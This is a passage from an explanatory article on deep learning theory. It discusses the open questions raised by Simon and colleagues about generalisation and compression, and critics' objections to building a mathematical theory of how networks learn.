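Of the ten open directions that Simon and colleagues list, the most important for generalisation is whether deep learning minimises some definable kind of complexity among functions with low loss. Candidate measures include the length of the shortest program, the size of a circuit and the norm of the weights. The results on matrix completion and single ReLUs have already ruled out some simple versions of this idea. Wilson's account requires it to be at least approximately true, because his guarantee is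 useful only for networks with short descriptions. Simon and colleagues think that some picture of learning as compression will probably prove right, but that researchers must study training itself to find out how it compresses.

They also ask how to define a feature, what a theory of natural data would look like, and why Adam and similar methods beat SGD on large language models.

### Objections to the programme

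Many researchers doubt that this work will ever explain the most capable models. Critics of learning mechanics say that it has mostly explained facts that people already knew. They accept μP as an exception, but note that one can get much of it from simple toy models or from experiments. Some much less mathematical work has arguably been more useful. For example, toy models of how a network stores more features than it has units led to tools that at least one leading AI company uses.

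Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory of large language models is a long way off. But they argue that partial theories can already help, as with μP and some newer optimisers, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. These points are reasons for patience but weak evidence that the theory will succeed.

Others think that researchers are studying the wrong thing and need a theory of data. They argue that sophisticated theories of training apply so poorly to the best models because the real complexity is in the data. Danhofer and colleagues similarly insist that a theory must include the compositional structure of the target. The usual reply is that data can't be the whole answer, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of text. Simon and colleagues want theories of both data and training. The experiments on artificial grammars support this position, since efficient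 learning in them needed both correlations in the data and features that could change.

A more radical objection is that there may be no single reason why deep learning works. Convolutional networks and transformers reach similar accuracy, and full-batch descent can replace random batches, so perhaps many combinations of ingredients are good enough and no one ingredient is essential. Simon and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from such similarities, because in physics, systems that differ in detail but behave alike often have a simple common cause. But the similarities are equally compatible with several causes that can replace one another, and distinguishing these possibilities would require removing more than one ingredient at a time.
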